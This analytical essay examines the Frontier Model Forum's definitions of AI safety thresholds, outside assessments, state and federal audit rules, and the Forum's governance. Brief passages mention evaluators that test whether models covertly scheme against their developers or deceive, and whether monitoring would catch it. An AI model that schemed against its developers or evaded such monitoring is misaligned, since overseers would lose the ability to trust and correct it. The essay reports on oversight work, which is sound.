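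The Forum doesn't narrow any of these words. Its June 2025 report on thresholds refers to waiting until "sufficient mitigations are in place". In *Frontier Mitigations*, the test is whether the residual risk is "acceptable", which depends on "factors including the deployment context and the broader risk landscape". That report also lists "target levels of residual risk", along with resources and technical constraints, among the factors that shape a developer's choice of safeguards. The developer therefore picks the target and then picks safeguards to meet it. If one company tolerates ten times as much residual risk as another, both can have adequate safeguards by the Forum's account.

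The Forum narrows what counts as good evidence, but not how much risk may remain. A checker using its texts could fault a company for never testing its safeguards, or for testing them only under easy conditions, but not for accepting too much risk after testing them well.

A single number probably can't settle whether a safeguard is adequate. If the Forum required models to refuse 99% of dangerous requests, a company could pass by choosing easier test questions, or by training its model to refuse half of all questions about medicine. A better approach is Anthropic's list of conditions that must stay true for its safeguards to keep working. An outsider who finds that one of these conditions no longer holds can tell that the company's argument has failed, without having to agree with the company about how much risk is acceptable.

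### Three purposes of an outside check

If developers judge for themselves whether a safeguard is adequate, the natural remedy is to have someone else assess it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* gives three purposes for such outside assessments.

Confirmation means that outsiders check the developer's own work. They may rerun its tests, examine whether the tests measure the right thing, or review the whole argument from results to release. In the earlier example, a new model scores 58% on a biology benchmark, against 61% for one already cleared. An outsider could rerun the benchmark to see whether the 58% was right. They could also examine the method, and might find that the questions test ordinary microbiology and have little to do with weapons. Or they could review the argument and ask whether a gap of 3 points justifies a release at all.

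Robustness means that outsiders test the same claims using different methods, which they choose themselves. The Forum's examples include METR, a research organisation that tests how well models can carry out AI research on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims). Robustness also covers attacks by outside experts on a model's safeguards.

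Supplementation means giving the developer skills or staff it lacks. For example, a company might hire a biosecurity specialist to help design its tests. The Forum acknowledged that such work is "less about evaluating claims" than about building tests for the developer to use.

This makes "third-party assessment" a very broad term. A company that hired the specialist could truthfully say that a third party helped assess its model, even though nobody outside had checked any of the company's conclusions. Readers of such an announcement need to know which of the three purposes the assessment served.

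The Forum wrote that open-ended testing "can also involve internal assessors who are sufficiently independent" of the teams that ran the original assessments. It may have meant that employees could work alongside outsiders. Read literally, though, the sentence lets a company count a check by its own staff from another department as an outside check.

The Forum came closest to a definition when it listed traits that effective assessments generally share: independence of judgement, technical rigour, a clear method, suitable expertise, and recommendations the developer can act on. The list is sensible, but it contains no rule about who selects the assessor, who pays, or whether the public sees the findings. The Forum also promised a follow-on publication relating its three purposes to established testing-industry terms such as "verification" and "validation", but its list of publications as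 of September 2026 does not include one.

### Conditions on access and security

Assessors can check only what developers let them see. The Frontier Model Forum advised developers to provide relevant documents, test results and sometimes supervised use of the model. It also advised them to share "only the minimum information necessary" and to protect intellectual property such as training data and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). Testing by independent methods typically requires more hands-on use of the model than confirmation does. Assessors must also show that they can keep sensitive material safe before they receive any.

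The security condition is easy to defend, since a careless assessor could leak a dangerous model. Limiting access to the minimum necessary is more problematic, because a developer that decides what is necessary can, even in good faith, leave out a document that would have raised doubts, and an assessor can hardly request a document it doesn't know exists. Rerunning a test exactly requires a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, and the Forum admitted that these are often difficult to provide.

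### What "where appropriate" allows

The report's stated subject is how members implement third-party assessments "where appropriate", and variants of the phrase recur throughout. A company that released a powerful model with no outside check could explain that the model was far from any threshold, that its own experts were better qualified, or that sharing the model was too risky. The Forum's report treats all of these as relevant considerations, so the company would not have departed from the report.

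The distance from a threshold is the weakest of these reasons. The Forum suggested that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from a threshold, while models near or past one might benefit from independent testing as well. That is a reasonable way to use scarce assessors, but it relies on the developer's own assessment of how far away the model is. If the developer wrongly concludes that the model is far from the threshold, it also loses the reason to bring in an independent tester who might have found the error.

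The Forum had practical grounds for its caution. It wrote that few organisations could do this work rigorously and securely. Demand was also growing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies. Requiring a check of every release could lead to rushed assessments or unqualified assessors. But the Forum could have kept the flexibility and still asked companies to publish which considerations they relied on whenever they went without an outside check.

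### The outside checks of 2026

Legislators, the White House and the companies themselves all proposed firmer arrangements in 2026. The table gives the position in early December.

| Check | Who chooses the assessor | What the assessor examines | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audits under Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | Whether the developer complies with its safety framework | Law since July 2026; audits begin in 2028 |
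| Independent verification organisations | In the usual design, the developer, from a list that officials approve | Whether the developer meets goals that officials set | Federal proposals |
| External auditor under the White House accord | OpenAI chose its own assessors | Internal safety controls | Voluntary agreement, signed in September 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | OpenAI chose its own | At OpenAI, mainly alignment and monitoring | Four assessors at OpenAI; Anthropic has made the same pledge |

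All of these arrangements give developers a large say in who checks them. That alone doesn't make the checks worthless, since companies also hire the accountants who audit their books. But accountants work under rules on conflicts of interest, and a regulator can discipline them. The Forum's report asks for independent judgement without such rules to protect it.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act goes further than the laws of California and New York by requiring developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). This requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. OpenAI endorsed the bill as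 "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country" (Mondaq, *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*).

An SB 315 audit falls outside the Forum's definition because the Forum excluded "regulatory compliance assessments" from its report. The audit still resembles what the Forum calls confirmation, since an outsider examines whether the developer did what it claimed. How closely it does so depends on how the auditor reads the framework. Suppose a framework allows a release once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An auditor could check whether the right people held the right meeting and recorded that conclusion, or whether the conclusion was correct.

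The law firm Cooley seems to expect something closer to a check of procedure. Its *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift towards making companies demonstrate that their processes are "actually operating as intended". Such an audit would catch a company that skipped its tests, but not one that ran every test and set itself a lenient standard.

The act contains a second outside check that fits the Forum's report better. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, a developer's framework must describe how the company reviews whether its safeguards are adequate before a release, and how it uses independent third parties to evaluate catastrophic risks and how well those safeguards work. This check covers the model and its safeguards as well as the paperwork. But the company writes the description. If it wrote that it uses third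 parties "where appropriate", the Forum's phrase would become part of a legally required document, and an auditor would have to decide what the company had promised.

Lawyers also differ on who will see the results. Hunton wrote that companies must publish audit reports, "summarized and appropriately redacted", and share them with the state. A table in the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists redacted summaries for the public and full reports for the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If the table is right, officials will be able to judge the auditor's reasoning as well as its conclusions. It won't be clear how this works in practice until 2028.

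### Verification bodies and the White House accord

An independent verification organisation is a private body that a government licenses to check AI developers. In the usual version, officials set the goals and approve the verifiers, and each developer hires one from the approved list. This would provide a way to accredit qualified assessors, which the Forum said was missing, and would stop a company from counting its own employees as an outside check. A verifier that tested models itself would probably have the traits on the Forum's list, though the Forum's exclusion of regulatory compliance might apply here too. Developers might favour the most lenient verifier, so much would depend on officials being willing to withdraw a licence.

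Congress had not enacted any of this by late November. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that on 19 November Representative Lori Trahan outlined a revised version of her FRONTIER Act and three other House members previewed a separate SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford thought the prospects for federal legislation looked grim if there were only a few months left to act, but put the odds "far from zero". The revised FRONTIER Act would set a federal floor, which would presumably leave Illinois free to keep its audits. On 18 November, California published a report, commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, that proposed independent monitors for AI laboratories. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, said he would work with the legislature on the report's recommendations starting in January.

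The White House accord, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is already in effect but voluntary. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The AI blogger Mowshowitz noted in *AI #188* that it was only "morally binding" and also called on companies to bring in embedded evaluators.

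The accord's auditor would meet the Forum's definition by testing whether the safeguards work, but not by checking only that a company has a risk committee and follows its procedures. The Forum left that kind of general AI auditing out of its report. OpenAI has taken the broader view of the auditor's role. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that it had agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls", and that its embedded evaluators support that commitment.

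### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for a time, with access to material that outsiders don't normally see. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. The last column of the table matches each assessor's work, as ITPro described it, to the nearest of the Forum's purposes.

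| Assessor | What it examines | Nearest purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Robustness |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to help with debugging and alignment | Supplementation |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Robustness, perhaps with some confirmation |
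| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss or could do better | Confirmation |

All four would count as third-party assessments under the Forum's definition, but they offer the public different things. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to helping OpenAI than to checking it. Transluce comes nearest to checking OpenAI's claims. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and will report to both the company and the public. Transluce announced the pilot on 13 November, so the six weeks would end in late December at the earliest.

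OpenAI's terms go beyond the Forum's report in several places. They include procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. The Forum has no rules on these. The terms also let assessors see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and talk to the responsible engineers. The Forum had singled out training data as something to protect.

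The terms, however, fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives access "based on what each evaluation needs", which is much closer to the Forum's "minimum information necessary" than to what an employee can see. This difference in access matters because an employee can come across a problem that nobody thought to include in an evaluation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and the value of their investigations, but argued that the arrangement "does not meet Altman's commitment". He allowed that it might plausibly satisfy the White House accord, and hoped OpenAI would use the pilot to move toward a fuller arrangement.

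In early December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay on pacing AI development. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI #197*, Amodei listed five things that AI legislation should include and described steps Anthropic had already taken on its own.

The four assessments at OpenAI deal mainly with models that might act against their developers. As ITPro describes them, none covers whether Astra's safeguards against cyber misuse leave an acceptable level of risk. OpenAI therefore still relies on its own judgement of what is sufficient to justify releasing Astra, even though it is letting four groups of evaluators work on site.

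## Whether developers and governments follow the Forum's definitions

A definition helps outsiders check a company's claims only if the people who write and enforce safety frameworks use it. A shared word doesn't show that they do. If Microsoft and the Forum both call uplift "meaningful", Microsoft may have followed the Forum, the Forum may have copied Microsoft, or both may have picked up the word elsewhere. Better evidence would be a citation of a Forum paper, a distinctive phrase that first appeared in one, or a company changing its position to match one.

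The order of events matters most for the biological threshold, because the Frontier Model Forum drew its May 2025 consensus from frameworks that its six members had already published. Their agreement with it at that time is therefore no evidence that they follow the Forum, and what they wrote afterwards is more informative.

### Members' wording after May 2025

The table compares the thresholds in the Forum's brief with later wordings for the five members other than Amazon. The later wordings come from the December 2025 edition of METR's survey of safety policies, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026).

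| Company | In the Forum's May 2025 brief | Later wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "significantly assist" people with basic STEM backgrounds | "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | The threshold no longer states a 2023 baseline |
| Google | "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" | Uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that adds "expected harm at severe scale" | Drops "significantly" and adds a baseline without generative AI |
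| Meta | Small cells "consistently execute" complex laboratory protocols | The same in December 2025; a newer framework uses "substantially contribute" | Later adds a term of degree |
| Microsoft | "meaningful uplift" to a medium-skilled actor | The same | None |
| OpenAI | "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021 | The same | None |

None of the five adopted the Forum's wording, in which a model significantly enables non-experts "compared to other available resources". Google changed its wording the most, and moved away from the Forum's. It removed the adjective that the Forum had treated as common to all the thresholds and named a baseline, which the Forum had left open. The Forum's discussion of baselines may have prompted Google to choose one, but nothing in the new wording indicates that it did.

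Anthropic's 2026 policy reuses the words "significantly help" and "create/obtain and deploy", which METR quotes from version 2.2. That version came out on 14 May 2025, two days after the Forum's brief. The Forum's appendix contains a different sentence about "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons. Comparing only the appendix with the 2026 policy would wrongly suggest that Anthropic had switched from "or" to "and" in response to the brief or later events. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy after 3.0, while the Forum's appendix still gives the wordings of May 2025.

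Anthropic's reasoning on marginal risk came closer to the Forum's. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. These rules would help expose the "risk creep" that the Forum had described eight months earlier. But Anthropic attributed its new approach to a collective action problem among developers and didn't credit the Forum, so there is no clear evidence that the Forum influenced it.

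Recommendations that an outsider can check with a yes or no are a better test. In March 2025 the Forum recommended publishing an example question from each biological benchmark, which is among its clearest pieces of advice. Reed and colleagues found no such question in the reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published soon afterwards, though the companies may have had little time to change reports they were already preparing.

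A missing citation means less for a member than for an outsider, because members help shape the Forum's papers and have little reason to cite them. Some shared definitions may also be private. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, under version 2.2, kept a list of specific CBRN capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic shared the list only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute and the Forum. The Forum may therefore know much more precisely than the public what Anthropic considers dangerous, and auditors and journalists without access to the list can't apply it.

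### Where members look for guidance

OpenAI names the Forum in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. CIO Dive reported that the framework was a response to California's AI safety law and also cited the European Union's code of practice. When assessing whether a model creates a risk of severe harm, OpenAI says it incorporates feedback "where appropriate" from researchers, governments and "industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum". This is evidence that OpenAI considers the Forum's feedback, but not that it uses the Forum's definitions to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

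OpenAI credits METR more specifically. It names METR's 2023 proposal for responsible scaling policies as an influence on its approach, alongside "industry best practices", but doesn't say in that passage whose practices it means. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023.

OpenAI also wrote its own definitions on a subject where the Forum had found no consensus. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex had depended on what "long-range autonomy" meant. Three months later, OpenAI's new framework included three tiers for loss of control. The highest tier covers a model that can "operate autonomously for extended, sustained periods of time". OpenAI calls most of this scheme exploratory and doesn't say how long an extended period is, so the tiers wouldn't have settled the dispute.

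Anthropic acknowledged the need for an outside interpreter more directly. It wrote in version 3.0 of its policy that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It said the best solution was for third parties to determine which safety arguments are adequate. It suggested that, until governments arrange this, "independent bodies" such as standards organisations and auditors might review the arguments. The policy's main text doesn't name the Forum, though Anthropic promised to promote its own recommendations through "industry groups".

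Google left itself more room to use the Forum's work. According to METR, Google reviews its framework at least once a year, drawing on sources such as research, evaluation results and "information shared through industry forums". That phrase probably includes the Frontier Model Forum, but it doesn't show whether the Forum's papers led to any changes.

### METR's survey of the same policies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a useful comparison because it covers much of the same material as the Forum's papers. METR is outside the Forum, though it works closely with some members and is one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. It published the first edition in August 2024, more than two months before the Forum's brief on the components of frameworks. For that edition, METR compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that all three included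 the thresholds, evaluations and safeguards that the Forum later listed as components.

By December 2025 the survey covered twelve companies. Six were Forum members, and the others were Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, xAI and Nvidia. METR recorded which of nine elements each policy contained. The next table shows the results by Forum membership.

| Element | Forum members, out of 6 | Other companies, out of 6 |
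|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 6 | 3 |
| Security for model weights | 6 | 5 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 6 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 6 | 3 |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 | 3 |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 6 | 1 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 6 | 3 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows its policy | 6 | 6 |
| A process for updating the policy | 6 | 6 |

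Members' policies contain 53 of a possible 54 elements, while non-members' contain 36. The Forum may have helped its members converge, but half of them had published frameworks before it described what one should contain. Members are also mostly larger companies with more staff to write detailed policies. The policy of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi that isn't a member, has all nine elements, while that of Amazon, a member, lacks one. With only six companies in each group, the gap could have many causes.

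In the summary table of its 2024 brief, the Forum described companies as committing to "pause development or deployment" if they lack adequate safeguards. METR treats these as separate commitments, and found that Amazon, a Forum member, had conditions for halting deployment but not development. The Forum's summary doesn't show this difference.

The Forum did not say which members held which view on the dangers frameworks should cover beyond CBRN and cyber risks, but METR lists the dangers each company covers. By December 2025, five of the six members, all but Meta, covered AI systems that automate AI research.

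METR doesn't claim authority over the companies either. It calls its survey "descriptive, not prescriptive", and warns that a gap between a policy and a legal requirement doesn't necessarily mean a company is breaking the law. It reproduces long passages from the policies, so readers can judge whether two companies mean the same thing. In its 63 footnotes, METR refers to the Forum once, as further reading on red teaming.

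### Companies outside the Forum

Some companies outside the Forum also focus on non-experts. Magic's policy describes a model that would let a non-expert "synthesize a viable pandemic agent", and G42's describes help to someone "with only introductory biology experience". Neither passage uses a word like "significant". Magic had published its policy by November 2024, so it can't have taken the idea from the Forum's 2025 brief. More likely, people who worry about biological weapons reach the same concern independently or learn it from the same experts.

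xAI took a different approach. According to the Future of Life Institute, its threshold for biological and chemical risks is that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. In the Forum's vocabulary, this is a test of safeguards rather than a capability threshold. A model that could guide a novice through every step of making a weapon would pass if it nearly always refused to. The advantage is that two people running the same test would probably agree on whether a model had passed, which the Forum's members can't promise for "significant" uplift. The disadvantage is that the result reveals little about what would happen if someone got past the refusals.

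Several other developers had no public framework to interpret. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Mistral, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI among the companies that had agreed to the Seoul commitments but hadn't yet published one. The Future of Life Institute also found none for Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai. If any of these companies later publishes thresholds that resemble the Forum's, that would be better evidence of the Forum's influence than agreement among its members, though the resemblance could still come from a common source.

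### What governments took from the Forum

The Forum has had regular opportunities to put its views to US officials. It was a founding member of the US AI Safety Institute's consortium in February 2024, and its Frontier Model Forum publications list includes five formal comments to government:

- September 2024: guidance on managing the misuse of dual-use models, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)
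- December 2024: the US AI Safety Institute's questions about chemical and biological models
- March 2025: the US government's AI Action Plan
- September 2025: NIST's outline of a standard for testing, evaluation, verification and validation
- March 2026: questions about the security of AI agents from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute

All five comments went to US bodies. The list contains no comment on the European code of practice, although all of the Forum's members operate in Europe. The comments show that the Forum took part in consultations, but they don't show whether the agencies adopted its definitions.

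The timing suggests that government also had some influence on the Forum. The Forum published its taxonomy of biological evaluations 17 days after answering the government's questions about biological models, and its brief on the security of AI agents three months after answering questions from CAISI. The officials' questions may have helped set the Forum's agenda, though it could already have been working on both papers. In the clearest case of borrowed wording, the Forum used a US government phrase to define red teaming in December 2024.

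Outside researchers cite the Forum. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed scientific review, lists the Forum's June 2025 report on risks and thresholds among its references. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment of companies' policies, cites the same report. These citations show that researchers consider the Forum worth consulting, but not that anyone treats it as the authority on what a company's promise means, especially when the companies' own policies appear in the same list of references.

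The European code is voluntary and helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its Measure 4.1, as METR quotes it, developers must define levels of risk in terms of model capabilities, much as the Forum prefers. But the levels must also be "measurable", whereas the Forum had left the size of a significant uplift to each developer's judgement. At least one must be a level that the model hasn't reached.

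OpenAI's response shows that a stricter rule may change little. Its framework describes a system that "quantifies model capabilities" for CBRN risks, with three numbered tiers. The second tier for biology repeats OpenAI's old threshold word for word, including the phrase "meaningful counterfactual assistance". The format is new, but anyone applying the threshold still has to decide how much assistance is meaningful.

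### "Industry-consensus best practices" in California law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The act doesn't define "industry-consensus best practices" or specify who decides which practices qualify.

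Nobody delegated that decision to the Forum. The Legislature did set out a procedure for letting an outside text replace its own rules on incident reporting. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on the subject if its requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter, and developers can then comply by following that document. A private body's paper can't qualify. According to *California's SB 53*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank unrelated to the Frontier Model Forum, earlier drafts gave the attorney general power to make rules about some of the act's definitions. Under the final version, the state's Department of Technology only recommends changes to the definitions of which models and developers the act covers.

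A paper by the Forum could still acquire legal weight in four steps:

1. A developer has to describe how it incorporates industry-consensus best practices.
2. It writes in its framework that it follows them, perhaps naming the Forum.
3. The act requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so this sentence becomes an enforceable promise. Breaking it can cost up to $1 million per violation.
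4. The attorney general, who alone can sue for these penalties, has to show what the consensus was. A brief in which the Forum announces an "emerging industry consensus" would be an obvious piece of evidence.

A court would then use the brief to determine what a term means. The developer would have made the Forum's definition part of its own promise, and the state would enforce that promise.

The brief could also help a developer defend itself. The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could cite the Forum to show that it had used a term in a sense common in the industry. The exemption wouldn't excuse a developer for failing to follow its own framework.

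The second step is the easiest for a developer to avoid. Under the act, a developer describes how it "approaches" incorporating best practices, so a company could write that it considers them where appropriate, or refer to them without naming a source, as OpenAI did. The fourth step is also open to challenge, because six companies aren't the whole industry and an emerging consensus may not yet be an established one. A defendant could cite METR's survey, which covers twice as many companies and found that three of them had no capability thresholds. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* favours a broader test than California's, with standards that adapt as best practices emerge among government and others as well as industry.

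A reference to the Forum would matter most for this legal argument if it appeared in the framework a company adopted to satisfy the California law. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet that law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI similarly has both a voluntary Preparedness Framework and a newer governance framework.

European rules may offer a similar route. The code of practice commits developers to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which METR (2025) interprets as requiring them to meet and exceed best practices. A regulator who accepted that interpretation would need to establish what the best practices were, and could consult the Forum's papers to do so.

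The California Legislature answered some questions that the Forum had left open. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The Forum's 2025 report had referred to economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI's governance framework, a compliance document, uses the law's figures rather than the Forum's, though it omits serious injuries.

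The act also sets a baseline by excluding risks from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the information comes from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't use this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. Amazon's and Meta's baselines, by contrast, include rivals' models. But the Legislature left other terms as vague as the Forum's. For example, a model must "materially contribute" to the harm, and the act doesn't define how much contribution is material.

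The attorney general would have the same difficulty enforcing a developer's promise to follow the industry consensus on biological thresholds. The Forum's brief would show that the threshold concerns significant help to non-experts, but not whether a particular model's help was significant. A promise to follow the Forum's advice on publishing example questions would be much easier to enforce, because anyone could check whether the report included them.

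## Who writes the definitions and the charge of capture

A court that relied on a Forum brief to decide what a developer had promised would be relying on a text from the developer's own trade association. The Forum calls itself an "industry-supported non-profit", which is accurate but might suggest a charity. It is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues and chambers of commerce. Unlike a charity, which has to serve the public, a business league may exist to advance its members' common interests. The Forum says it also provides public benefits, which its tax status allows.

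### Six companies and six directors

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists one director from each member company.

| Company | Director | Post at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
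| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Four of the six job titles refer to policy or global affairs, and none refers to research. So most of the people who oversee the Forum probably handle their companies' dealings with governments as part of their jobs. Policy staff don't necessarily write the briefs, though, since the companies' own biosafety experts take part in the working groups.

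According to the Forum's tax return for its first year, July 2023 to June 2024, reproduced on the website Siviq, each voting member could appoint one director. The company directors worked about an hour a week for the Forum, which did not pay them.

In its tax return, the Forum counted four of the board's five voting members as "independent". The four were presumably the directors from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the fifth was Meserole, the executive director. The form defines independence by payments and dealings between a director and the non-profit itself, so an employee of a member company can qualify. A reader unaware of this definition might think that outsiders had a majority.

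According to the annual report, the Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. Membership dues supplied all but $1,096 of its income in the year covered by the tax return. Both revenue totals would fit a fee of $500,000 per company, paid by the four founders in 2024 and by all six members in 2025, though neither document states the fee. If the members pay equally, losing one would cost the Forum a sixth of its income. That gives its staff a reason not to offend any member, although there is no public evidence that a member has ever threatened to leave over a brief.

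### Who may join

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, as it stood in June 2025, requires applicants to be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, to have a track record of safety, and to commit to taking part in the Forum's activities and paying towards its work for at least three years.

For membership, the Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A developer somewhat behind the leaders could therefore qualify.

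The safety criterion is firmer than much of the Forum's briefs. A company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also provide evidence that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and that it supports research including third-party evaluations. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published guidelines, but would find it harder to check whether a review could stop a release.

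The Forum doesn't state on the page who decides whether an applicant meets these criteria. The closest answer is in its tax return, which gives voting members "the exclusive right to appoint members". The Forum wrote this in response to a question about how it fills its board, so "members" may mean directors rather than new companies. Outsiders have no vote in either case, because existing members either admit new companies themselves or appoint the board that oversees the people who do.

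The criteria also limit the Forum's "consensus" to agreement among large developers that had accepted the basic case for safety frameworks before joining. Universities, civil society groups and government institutes can't become members because they don't develop or deploy frontier models at scale. A company that considers catastrophic risks exaggerated would have to say otherwise in public before it could join.

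### The advisory board

The founders originally planned to give outsiders a formal role. Around the time of its launch, the Frontier Model Forum said it would establish an advisory board "over the coming months" to help guide its "strategy and priorities", with members from a range of backgrounds. Reuters (2023) reported in October that the Forum still planned to do so in the coming months.

By September 2024, the Frontier Model Forum had removed the deadline from its website, where it wrote that its work "will also be informed by" a global advisory board of leaders from across the field, including academia and civil society. By September 2026, it had removed that sentence too, but kept the one about an operating board of members' representatives.

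The Forum doesn't appear to have announced the appointment of an advisory board. Its annual report lists its directors, the supporters of its research fund and some of its grantees, but no advisory board members. The Forum may have consulted an informal group, or decided that its expert working groups served the purpose better. It doesn't appear to have explained the change publicly.

An advisory board could have influenced the Forum's priorities, though it would not have had a vote. Outsiders might have asked why the Forum had defined one term and not another. The working groups are a poor substitute, because experts who join a group on biological thresholds arrive after someone has chosen the subject.

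### What capture means

The charge of capture is that firms steer rules, or the interpretation of rules, towards their own interests. Academic definitions differ on whether capture must leave the public worse off. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention of any kind. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected risks of AI, uses a narrower definition, in which regulation moves away from the public interest and towards the interests of particular groups. The Forum would contribute to capture under Dal Bó's definition whenever an agency took its advice, even if the advice was excellent. Under the narrower definition, a critic would also have to show that the public was worse off as a result.

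Both definitions assume a public authority to capture, and the Forum has never been one. The companies founded it, and *Beyond Training* (2026) uses it as a reference case of self-regulation, in which the participants set the standards themselves. The charge must therefore be that the Forum's definitions serve its members, and that officials, auditors or courts may then adopt them as if they were neutral.

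*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capture "need not be a corrupt" process, and counts the risk of it among the reasons to avoid a central government regulator. Handing the Forum's work to an agency would not necessarily remove that risk, since the agency would need information from the same companies.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains why AI is especially prone to regulatory capture. The technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and they know far more about it than their regulators do. Policymakers who recognise their own ignorance ask those companies for advice, and the companies have an interest in what that advice is.

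### Choosing what to define

Members can influence the Forum's output by choosing its subjects. The Forum concentrates on CBRN weapons and advanced cyber threats. Its membership criteria also require companies to acknowledge "societal risks", but its main texts on thresholds don't define when such a risk becomes unacceptable. *Brainrot* objects that company-led initiatives shape the current priorities of AI safety, and argues that they overlook dangers such as addiction and the loss of human skills.

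A narrow scope is reasonable for a small organisation. The Forum hired its first employee other than Meserole in March 2024 and could hardly have covered every harm attributed to AI. Its treatment of autonomy is harder to explain by its size. The Forum's annual report lists "model autonomy", CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities as examples of the capabilities of concern that members may tell one another about. The Forum has written briefs or reports on thresholds for CBRN and cyber, but has no equivalent text on autonomy, the term at the centre of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. Members may disagree about autonomy, as the Forum acknowledged in 2024, but the lack of a text still leaves each company free to define the term for itself.

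A definition can include a company's own interest, as with "distillation", which means training one model on the outputs of another. In testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026, Meserole described the dangerous kind as distillation at industrial scale and "outside a model provider's terms of service". A company writes its own terms of service, so it helps decide which distillation counts as dangerous.

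Copying a model raises a safety concern because the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. But the concern would be the same if the copying company had permission. The reference to terms of service protects the developer's business as well as the public.

### Who pays for the tests

The companies also help pay for research that others use to judge their models. Reuters reported that the Forum announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million in initial commitments. In its annual report, the Forum calls the fund a $12 million initiative. The money came from the four founding companies and four philanthropic supporters: Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The Forum doesn't say how much of it came from the companies.

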